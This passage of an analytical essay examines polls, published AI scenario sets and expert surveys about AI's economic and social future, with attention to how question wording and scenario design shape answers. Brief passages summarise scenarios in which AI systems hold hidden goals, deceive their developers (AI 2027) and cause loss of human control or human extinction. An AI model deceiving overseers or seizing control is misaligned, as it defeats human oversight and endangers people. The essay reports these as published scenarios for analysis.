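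After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the six forecasts differed significantly between the two years. This is compatible with the change in Budapest, because using a chatbot may affect people's worries about next year without affecting how they think society would treat a sentient machine. The averages are hard to interpret because individual answers varied a good deal and a 3 could mean either a moderate amount or that the respondent had no idea. Since the researchers supplied the scenario, the survey shows how people fill it in, not whether they would have thought of it.

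More recent polling suggests that many Americans still don't expect AI to become much more capable. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring and asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in a decade.

| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
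| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 13% |

In the same poll, 61% said AI would affect society a lot. Both views can be right, because AI that barely improves could still spread widely. But the small differences between people's ratings for now and for a decade from now resemble the error that Wagenaar and Sagaria found when people extended growing series. The two sets of ratings may be similar partly because of the questionnaire, since people who rate 15 tasks and then rate them again for a later date may repeat their answers. The scale also has no room for improvement beyond "much better than people".

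### One answer per person

Polls about AI's long-run effect usually allow each person one answer, so the spread of answers doesn't show how many futures each person considers possible. Suppose everyone in a town of 100 people sees a 45% chance that AI will make life better, a 35% chance that it will make life worse and a 20% chance of no real change. If they all choose the most likely outcome, the poll will show 100% expecting improvement. In a second town, 45 people are certain life will get better, 35 are certain it will get worse and 20 are certain nothing will change. The poll there will show a wide range of opinion, although no one in the town considers more than one future possible.

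The usual answer options also make people combine different kinds of effects into one judgment. Someone who expects better medicine and lower wages has to decide whether that makes the future "better" or "worse". Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, comes closer to allowing both, because people could answer that AI's impact over the next 20 years would be "equally positive and negative". According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), 16% expected a positive effect on society and 40% a negative one.

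These two figures leave out 44% of the public. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), between 23% and 32% chose the mixed answer, depending on their age and on whether the question was about society or themselves, but the chart omits them. The mixed answer is ambiguous, since people might choose it because they expect both large benefits and large harms, or because they think AI is as likely to turn out well as badly.

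YouGov offered "neither positive nor negative" in place of Pew's mixed answer, and found that 31% expected a positive effect on society and 46% a negative one. Among people who took a side, 60% were negative in YouGov's poll and 71% in Pew's, so Pew's mixed answer may have attracted more mild optimists than mild pessimists. The comparison is rough because YouGov didn't specify 20 years and the samples differed. To measure the effect of the answer options, a pollster would have to randomly assign respondents to one set or the other within a single survey.

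People who choose the mixed answer may still have firm opinions. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 57% of those who expected equal good and harm from AI said the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative effect and 43% of those who expected a very positive one. Combining the mixed answers with "not sure" would hide this difference.

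Whether a survey offers "not sure" as an answer can also matter. CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May on whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs, and its results include no "not sure" answers. YouGov asked a similar question about six weeks earlier and recorded "not sure" answers.

| Effect of AI on the number of US jobs | YouGov | CBS News |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 64% | 65% |
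| Increase | 7% | 18% |
| No effect | 11% | 17% |
| Not sure | 18% | not reported |

The share expecting fewer jobs is almost the same in both polls, so that result looks reliable. But the share expecting more jobs is more than twice as high in the CBS News poll. Some people with no firm view probably chose one of the less popular answers when they had to pick one, though the wording also differed slightly. Neither poll let people say that AI will destroy clerical jobs first and create other jobs later. YouGov's respondents also had different expectations for their own industries than for the country, with only 41% of employed people expecting fewer jobs in their industry and 31% expecting no effect.

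When people can choose several answers, many do. YouGov let them select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned", 31% "curious" and 23% "hopeful". Those who selected any feeling selected about three on average. This suggests that a single choice hides part of what people think, although having mixed feelings is not the same as expecting several futures.

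However, the answer options don't fully explain the results of these polls. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who felt both equally fell from 45% to 37%. Since people could give the mixed answer throughout, its decline probably reflects a real change in mood. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes.

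Surveys can also let people answer in their own words. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* sorts voters' written comments into themes, and the first two are lost jobs and the difficulty of telling what is true. Both are much closer to what the later Budapest students worried about than to the plot of *Terminator*. Open answers also have a weakness, because people tend to write whatever comes to mind first and may leave out futures they could describe.

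A better questionnaire would combine the two approaches by asking people to list the futures they can think of and then divide 100 points among them by likelihood, with a separate line for "something else". A survey of economic forecasts that included members of the public asked for probabilities but supplied the futures, dividing AI progress into slow, moderate and rapid. People given a ready-made list may assign too little probability to whatever is missing from it, as the students and mechanics did when they judged why a car wouldn't start.

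## What published AI scenarios include and leave out

Governments, think tanks and AI companies have published several sets of AI scenarios, usually ending in 2030. These sets are useful evidence of how people narrow the future, because anyone can check which possibilities vary between scenarios and which stay the same.

Two of the most detailed sets of scenarios come from public bodies. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, contains four: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also contains five,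 each with two endings. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, contains three for the American economy.

| Set | Scenarios | What varies | Horizon | How the authors made it | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 4, plus 8 variants | Pace of capability progress | 2030 | Literature review, nine expert interviews, extrapolated trends | None assigned |
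| UK government | 5 | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses, global cooperation | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Combinations of six uncertainties, tested with experts | Outside its scope |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5, with 10 endings | Speed of progress and concentration of development | Around 2030, though one epilogue reaches 2196 | Expert consultation and systematic combination of factors | Futures described as plausible, not predicted |
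| Anthropic Institute | 3 | Pace of AI and disruption to workers | 2030 | Economic model | None attached |

Two other sets have four scenarios and stop at 2030. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines the advance of AI with the development of workers' skills. Snyder wrote *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (2026) for business leaders, after six months of seeing new signals about AI point in very different directions.

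The four sets in the table give no probabilities for their scenarios, but they do include views about likelihood. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected AI in 2030 to match Progress Slows or Progress Continues, but accepted that a much wider range was plausible. The web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* says that futures without disruption are unlikely, even if AI gets no better. Korinek and colleagues include such a future as the modest one of their three scenarios. In it, unemployment in 2030 is 3.9%, compared with 3.8% without AI.

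### Is speed the only thing that varies?

The OECD's main scenarios differ almost entirely in how fast AI improves. Hobbs and colleagues rated nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. No ability is rated lower in a faster scenario than in a slower one. Problem solving, for instance, rises from 2 to 3 to 4 to 5. They assumed that the abilities would keep improving at roughly their current relative rates, then added variants in which they don't. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of the Progress Continues scenario, systems gain much better judgement but still can't learn reliably on the job. Seven of the eight variants change only one to three of the nine ratings. The eighth, superintelligence, raises all nine and so continues the pattern of the main scenarios.

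The British set is different. Its authors scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, and two scenarios share the lowest capability score while differing on everything else. (The approximate scores come from the published charts.)

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Access to advanced AI | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | about 3 |
| Job losses | 1 | 2 to 3 |
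| Global cooperation | 3 | about 2 |

In Slow Burn, the public distrusts AI, employers limit what it may do unsupervised, and few jobs disappear in health or education. In Open Frontier, equally capable systems are cheap and widely available, and more organisations and criminals use them. The hospital planner might reasonably train a different number of clerks for each future, but a forecast of AI capability would not help her decide which future to plan for.

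The British set still groups its five scenarios by how fast AI capabilities advance, with two for slower progress, two for continued progress and one for a take-off. It therefore gives planners only one version of very rapid progress, in which AI systems have hidden goals and countries neglect safety as they race each other. It has no scenario in which progress is equally rapid and governments cooperate. Özcan and colleagues offer more variety, because their take-off scenario has both a prosperous ending and one in which people lose control.

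Korinek and colleagues' scenarios vary along two dimensions, pace and disruption, which rise together. Their model follows three quantities that determine how much AI adds to output: the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect (*m*), the share of those tasks on which people use it (*d*), and the productivity gain when they do (*a*, measured in logarithms). A fourth quantity is the share of AI use that replaces a worker rather than assisting one. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and converted the answers into the same quantities.

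| Value in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Median survey answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Use on those tasks (*d*) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Productivity gain (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Share of use that replaces a worker | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +8.6% |

The effect on output depends on the product *m* × *d* × *a*, which is 0.012 in the modest scenario, 0.054 in the substantial one and 0.24 in the extreme one. The extreme product is 20 times the modest one, although no single factor is more than three times as large. Most of the gap between the scenarios therefore comes from raising all three factors together. If capability reached its extreme value while use and productivity stayed modest, the product would be 0.03. By a rough proportion, GDP would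 then be about 4% higher than without AI, well below the substantial scenario.

The survey answers are a mixture of this kind. The median respondent expected AI to be nearly as capable as in the extreme scenario, but also expected people to use it on only 40% of what it could do, and half of that use to assist workers. The resulting GDP is close to that of the substantial scenario, but the public got there by a different route from the economists. (The GDP figure covers only the 3,259 people who answered all the questions.)

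In a footnote, Korinek and colleagues model another mixture, which combines the pace of the substantial scenario with the disruption of the extreme one and assumes that the supply of capital responds only weakly. GDP is 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of what GDP would have been. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as without AI. Part of the difference comes from the assumption about capital. Even so, someone who assumes the three scenarios run from mild to severe would not suspect that workers as a whole could do worse in a future with much less growth.

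The speed of capability progress is the only thing that all four sets vary. This agreement would mean more if the teams had worked separately. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Hobbs and Docherty, who worked on the OECD scenarios, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027. Korinek and colleagues use AI 2027 as a benchmark for their extreme case. The OECD and British teams both rely on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete on its own. Speed may also have become the common axis because it is the easiest thing about AI to plot on a graph.

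### How the OECD turned four speeds into numbers

Hobbs and colleagues illustrated each scenario with the length of software task that AI would complete at least half the time in mid-2030. They measured length by how long a human expert would need. For each scenario, they started from the 2025 length of about two hours and applied a different rule.

| Scenario | Rule | Software task in mid-2030 |
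|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | The length doubles once more, then stops | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doublings continue at the current rate | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

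*T*(*r*ⁿ − 1) / (*r* − 1) months,

or simply *nT* months when *r* = 1. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months, and there are 57 months between October 2025 and July 2030. At a constant rate that allows about eight doublings, which turn two hours into roughly 565 hours. With *r* = 1.3 there is time for fewer than five, which give about 52 hours. These results match the OECD's "24 days" and "2 days" only if a day has 24 hours. A reader who assumes eight-hour working days would take both scenarios to be about a third as ambitious as they are.

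Under the accelerating rule with *r* = 0.9, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 70 months, so the formula gives an infinite task length before the end of 2031. No real system could follow it that far. By mid-2030 it already gives about 130,000 hours, or 15 years of nonstop work, so "more than a month" covers an enormous range. The gap between the third and fourth scenarios is much larger than the gap between the first and second, although the four names make the scenarios look evenly spaced.

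The lowest figure, four-hour tasks in 2030 under Progress Stalls, went out of date almost at once. The Government Office for Science cites a METR measurement of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month in which the OECD published its scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues had used information only up to October 2025. A planner who took "stalls" to mean four-hour tasks would have been planning for a level that AI had already passed on METR's measure. The Government Office for Science warns that METR's figure comes from software tasks at partial reliability and doesn't show how independently AI can work elsewhere. Progress could also still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues mention the possibility that it continues until 2027 and then stops.

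### Which futures are missing

Published AI scenarios include some things that a sceptical reader might suspect they omit. Both of the slower British scenarios include a financial crash, in which AI companies lose much of their market value in 2028. In one ending by Özcan and colleagues, AI shares plunge and start-ups fail, but people keep using cheap AI tools. Both sets also include loss of control over AI. One OECD variant covers robots, and in the think tank's take-off scenario, factories make tens of thousands of robots a month. Korinek and colleagues leave out catastrophe, politics, business cycles, financial turmoil and rapid advances in robotics, and they list these omissions themselves.

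A complete stall is less common than the OECD's list might suggest. Even the lowest capability score in the British scenarios describes AI substantially better than today's, and progress in the scenarios with that score slows only after 2028. Özcan and colleagues include a plateau, but in one of its two endings a huge training run succeeds and progress resumes.

Scenarios in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it are harder to find. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume better AI leads to more adoption, and that law, culture or restricted access could prevent this. Hobbs and colleagues note in passing that rapid technical progress could coincide with slow public adoption, but they don't develop the idea in any of their four scenarios or eight variants. In the economic model, use rises with capability in all three scenarios. Yet a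 future with capable but little-used AI matters most to the hospital planner, whose calculation depended more on when hospitals adopt the software than on what it can do.

Scenarios that end in 2030 also can't distinguish a transformation that takes 30 years from a disappointment, because the two would look much alike in 2030. In one hypothetical future, adoption levels off at 20% of suitable tasks and is halfway there in 2030. In another, it grows slowly but eventually reaches 90%, with its midpoint in 2044. Using the S-shaped formula from the planner's forecast, with a growth rate *k* of 0.15 for the slower curve, adoption in 2030 is about 10% in both futures. By 2060 it is 20% in the first and 83% in the second. These futures call for very different schools, pensions and training programmes.

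The British authors partly address this problem by adding an outlook to 2040. In Slow Burn, organisations may eventually learn to use AI well, or AI may have only a modest lasting effect on the economy, as the authors think information technology did in the 1990s. Korinek and colleagues write that AI's small effects on employment so far could mean either that the modest scenario is under way or that a more extreme one has only just begun.

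Scenario writers also had to make a deliberate effort to include good futures. The UK Government Office for Science drafted an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 and published it two years later as the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. For the new edition, it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, so it added Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms, people stay involved in most tasks and countries agree on safety standards. The earlier imbalance resembles what Vicsek and Pinter found in Budapest, where students described disasters in much more detail than improvements. Another, simpler explanation is that the British scenarios assume the UK government does nothing new about AI, so that officials can test policies against them, and this makes the futures worse than they might be.

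### AI 2027 and its title

AI 2027 is far better known than any of these sets, and it tells a single story with two endings. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Lifland, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Their small research group, the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research until, late in 2027, its systems far surpass its staff. Researchers then find evidence that the newest system is deceiving them. In the "race" ending, the company keeps going because it fears losing to China, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, it goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control, although a very small group of them holds most of the power.

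The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each stage what would plausibly happen next. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They added the hopeful branch later, from roughly the same starting point, because the first version had ended in disaster. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

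This procedure is good at producing a coherent story but not a probable one, since a long chain of plausible steps can still be very unlikely as a whole, as the planner's four-step scenario showed. The branching also covers less than it seems to, because the two endings divide only after AI has automated most AI research. They vary what people do about very rapid progress, and neither allows for slow progress. The OECD's four main scenarios cover four speeds of progress but include much less about what people do.

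Many readers took the title as a firm forecast. The authors later explained on the scenario's website that when they published, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail, the most likely year (the mode) can differ considerably from the year by which the chance reaches 50% (the median). The following figures are invented.

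| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 48% | 100% |

If no later year has more than 10%, a forecaster with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year, even though the median is 2029 and there is a 75% chance that the event comes after 2027 or not at all. A story needs specific dates, and the mode is a natural choice for them, but a title with one year in it leaves out the rest of the distribution. The authors chose that title, so they deserve some of the blame for the confusion. The confusion is separate from how well the story's dates have held up, since a badly misread scenario can still turn out to be fairly accurate.

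### Are there only two sides?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) in the same month as AI 2027, and readers soon contrasted the two. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into useful products and persuading organisations to reorganise around those products are separate steps, and the later ones are slow. They also expect people to keep control of AI, and want governments to make society more resilient instead of preparing mainly for superintelligence.

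AI 2027 is a scenario with dates and characters, while Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* is an argument about how technologies spread, so the two are less alike than pairing them suggests. AI 2027 fits easily at the fast end of the OECD's scale. *AI as Normal Technology* has no obvious place on that scale because it allows capability to keep rising while use lags far behind. Most of the scenario writers left a similar combination undeveloped, and a scenario built on it would have to extend well beyond 2030.

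Writers from both sides later looked for points of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a much stronger form of artificial general intelligence, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived within a few years. Much of their dispute is therefore about whether and when that will happen. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has since published another scenario, AI 2040, so even one side has offered more than one future. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, has described two hopeful pathways that belong to neither side.

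*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) identifies three camps in manifesto-style texts about AI: people who fear that it will destroy humanity, people who want to accelerate it, and critical scholars who focus on the harm it does now. The paper compares what each camp wants from the future, what it thinks is wrong with the present, how it views science and technology, and how much control it thinks people have. The first two camps have similar views on how fast AI will advance, because both expect it to become enormously powerful, but they disagree about whether that is good. The third camp is mainly concerned with inequality and who suffers from existing systems, which hardly depends on how fast AI advances.

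Oldenburg and Papyshev chose their texts to represent the three camps, so the study can't show how much AI writing belongs to each or how many writers fit none of them. People also state their positions most starkly in manifestos. Sorting a large random sample of articles would better test whether the debate has narrowed, though the result would still depend on how many categories the researchers used.

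The scenario sets are poor evidence that published views of AI's future fall into two extremes. Three of the five British scenarios lie between a take-off and Slow Burn, and most of the OECD's interviewees expected one of the two middle scenarios. If public debate has become a contest between catastrophe and business as usual, people's choice of which works to quote is a more likely cause than a lack of scenarios in between.

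### What a short list shows about its authors

People who publish four or five scenarios may have thought of others. They have to keep the report short enough for busy officials to read, and they can leave out a future they consider quite likely if another scenario already makes the same point. The British office recorded how it chose the scenarios for its first edition. It took two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team removed those that seemed incoherent, which left 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The experts were judging usefulness, so a future's absence from the final set is weak evidence that they thought it unlikely.

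The other authors also considered more possibilities than their headline numbers of scenarios suggest. Hobbs and colleagues say that their scenarios do not cover every plausible future. Korinek and colleagues built an online tool that lets users choose their own values for the main quantities, which allows any number of mixtures. None of these sets is especially narrow when judged by what the authors considered.

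People judging why a car wouldn't start gave far too little probability to causes missing from their list, even though they were warned that it was probably incomplete. Officials may likewise underestimate the probability of missing scenarios, even after reading that a set is not exhaustive. They see the five scenarios chosen in the British vote but not the eight rejected.

The effect could be larger when many people use one list. The Government Office for Science wants its scenarios to serve as a shared baseline across the British government, so that departments can compare their plans and don't each have to pay for their own research. But a future missing from the baseline may then be missing from every department's plans. The office reduces this risk by encouraging departments to develop more specific versions for their own fields. A health department could use its version to add the hospital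 planner's missing case, in which the software is excellent and hospitals are slow to buy it.

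## Expert surveys that divide AI progress into slow, moderate and rapid

Scenario sets mostly leave readers to judge how likely each future is. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people to give probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030 and to forecast the American economy under each. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy (the "AI experts" below), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

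The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers adjusted for experience and region but could not adjust for the traits that made people willing to complete such a long survey.

### Three levels of capability

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
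| Freelance software jobs | AI can do half of those that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all of those that take five days | AI is better than every freelance engineer |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Work that took years takes months or days |
| Robots | They unload dishwashers in some homes | They do the dishes as quickly as people | They can help in any home or factory |

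A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios described what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay its use. The rapid scenario is therefore compatible with a future in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it. Most published sets of scenarios omit this possibility.

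| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Several of the researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts. Its summary of the paper, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that AI experts on average gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, and economists gave 61%. But people within each group disagreed widely. For example, a quarter of the economists gave slow progress a probability of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

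### From capability to the economy

Respondents forecast average gross domestic product (GDP) growth and the labour-force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. Growth had averaged 2.4% a year over the previous five years, and the participation rate was 62.6% in January 2025. Each cell below gives the group's median forecast, first overall and then assuming rapid progress by 2030.

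| Group | Annual growth, 2025–29 | Annual growth, 2045–49 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% / 3.3% | 2.5% / 3.5% | 58.3% / 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% / 3.7% | 3.0% / 5.3% | 60.0% / 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% / 3.7% | 2.5% / 4.0% | 58.2% / 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% / 3.5% | 2.8% / 4.5% | 60.0% / 57.7% |

For 2030, the economists forecast a participation rate of 61% overall and about 59% with rapid progress. Their overall growth forecast is close to the recent average but higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were near 2%. Because growth compounds, a difference of one percentage point would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast.

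Labor force participation would fall somewhat even without AI because the population is aging. To estimate AI's share of the fall, Karger and colleagues compared the slow and rapid scenarios. From 62% in early 2026, participation falls by 2.8 points by 2050 with slow progress and by 7 points with rapid progress. Among about 270 million people aged 16 and over, the 4.2-point difference is roughly 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. They note that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect.

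It may seem odd that economists expect much better AI and ordinary growth. But their answers fit together. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

which matches their overall forecast, though averaging medians is only approximate. Doubling the probability of rapid progress to 28%, and shrinking the other two in proportion, raises the result only to 2.6%. If the probabilities stayed the same but rapid progress brought growth of 30% a year, a rate that some researchers have discussed, the result would be 6.2%. The economists' forecast is close to trend mainly because they expect even very capable AI to change growth by about a percentage point.

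In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others expected an ageing population, trade wars, or shortages of energy and chips to offset some of the gains.

### Separating two kinds of disagreement

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about AI's economic effects mostly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the forecasts, a standard measure of spread, into parts.

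The researchers took each person's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile forecasts, both overall and assuming rapid progress, and fitted a probability distribution to each set. From these distributions and the person's probability of rapid progress, they calculated what that person must expect if progress is not rapid, treating slow and moderate progress as one scenario. They dropped the minority of answers that gave an impossible result, such as a negative variance.

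Suppose someone picks an economist at random, picks a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and then draws a growth rate from the economist's distribution for that scenario. If they repeat this many times, the growth rates will vary for four reasons.

| Source of variation among economists | Growth, 2025–29 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is uncertain about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
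| Economists disagree about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is uncertain which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

On both questions, disagreement about the economy (second row) is far larger than disagreement about the speed of AI progress (fourth row). The first two rows account for about 95% of the variation in growth, so someone who learned which scenario had happened would still know little about growth.

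The fourth row is small for a reason that the paper's derivation makes clear. Let *p* be each economist's probability of rapid progress, *m*ᵣ the group's average forecast if progress is rapid, and *m*ₛ its average forecast if it is not. The variance from disagreement about speed is then

Var(*p*) × (*m*ᵣ − *m*ₛ)²

Disagreement about the speed of AI progress can matter only as much as speed affects the outcome. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Weighted by these probabilities, average expected growth is 7.6% with rapid progress and 2.24% without it, a gap of 5.36 points. The variance of the probabilities, Var(*p*), is 0.0225, so disagreement about speed contributes 0.0225 × 5.36², or about 0.65. This is 11% of the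 total variance, compared with 3% from disagreement within the scenarios. Cunningham would be right about these two forecasters. For the real economists, the gap is only about one point, so even large differences in *p* have little effect.

Merging slow and moderate progress hides some disagreement about speed, because an economist who is sure of slow progress and one who is sure of moderate progress are counted in the same scenario. But the merging can't explain the result for growth. Even if half the economists had been certain of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress, the 0.6-point gap between the two median forecasts would produce only about 4% of the total variance.

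The figures for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe capability in 2030, and AI could improve a great deal or very little in the following 20 years. Two economists who both assume slow progress by 2030 may expect quite different AI in 2050. Some of the 39.7% in the table could therefore be disagreement about AI, so the growth forecasts to 2029 are better evidence against Cunningham's view.

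Another weakness, which Karger and colleagues discuss, is that respondents may have pictured different things under the same label. One person might imagine progress that barely qualifies as rapid, and another might imagine progress far beyond that threshold. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics, and the researchers take this consistency as a sign that the problem is small. This is somewhat reassuring, but many respondents could agree on that pattern and still differ about how far software would be ahead of robotics.

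### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, known as LEAP, that surveys the same experts every month for three years, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, economics, AI companies and policy research. For numerical questions, the experts usually give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and they explain their reasoning in writing. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

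Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within each expert and 51% from disagreement between experts. In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2029, disagreement produced only about 16%. This is probably partly because growth has a long record that every respondent could see, whereas many LEAP questions concern things with almost no record. For example, a quarter of the experts expected that in 2040 most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%. A quarter also saw more than an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, while another quarter put the chance below 30%.

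In February 2026, LEAP members also answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample, and slow progress 25% instead of 40%. The two groups contained different people and were surveyed at different times, so these differences don't show that anyone changed their mind. Median growth forecasts for the years to 2029 were 2.5% in both groups. This is consistent with the variance decomposition, in which economists who were more optimistic about AI had much the same expectations for the economy.

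LEAP's computer scientists, a group missing from the original survey, expected rapid progress to have larger effects. Their median forecast for growth to 2029 in that scenario was 5%, compared with 3% among LEAP's economists, and they expected participation to fall to 50% by 2050. A survey with more computer scientists and fewer economists would have produced forecasts of larger changes for the same scenario.

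### How questions shape the answers

Karger and colleagues told respondents that some capabilities might advance slowly while others advanced quickly, but respondents still had to choose the scenario that would be the best overall match. Someone who expects AI to outdo every software engineer while robots can barely unload a dishwasher could reasonably choose any of the three, so a reader could not infer those expectations from the choice.

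The survey has no "none of these" option, so the slow scenario, the lowest of the three, also has to cover everything below it. Someone who thinks AI will stop improving must choose "slow", the same answer as someone who expects steady gains. Murphy and colleagues summarise the slow scenario as progress levelling off close to where it is now, although in that scenario AI can do half of all day-long freelance software jobs as cheaply and reliably as a person. Splitting "slow" into a stall, a reversal and gradual improvement might have raised the total probability that respondents gave it.

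Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have anchored on the historical data displayed prominently on the forecasting screen. The data shown to respondents can also be wrong. LEAP told its experts that generative AI assisted with 2% of American work hours, but a revised version of the underlying study put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, nine times the figure they were given but only about four times the midpoint of the revised range.

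LEAP's first survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each of the three scenarios in 2030 as the closest match to actual progress. Murphy and colleagues initially reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance, and later corrected the wording. A predicted share of votes is not the same as the probability of a scenario. Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that AI takes off so obviously that every panellist would choose "rapid", and a 40% chance that it stalls and nobody would. The expert could answer 100%, the most likely share, or 60%, the average share, and it was unclear from the question which one to give.

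The best-known wording effects come from surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. As Karger and colleagues note, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers and found a median estimate of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks. Other researchers in the same survey estimated when every occupation could be fully automated, and their median was 2116. An occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of tests, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons, priests and childminders. People may also doubt that doing each task separately amounts to doing a job.

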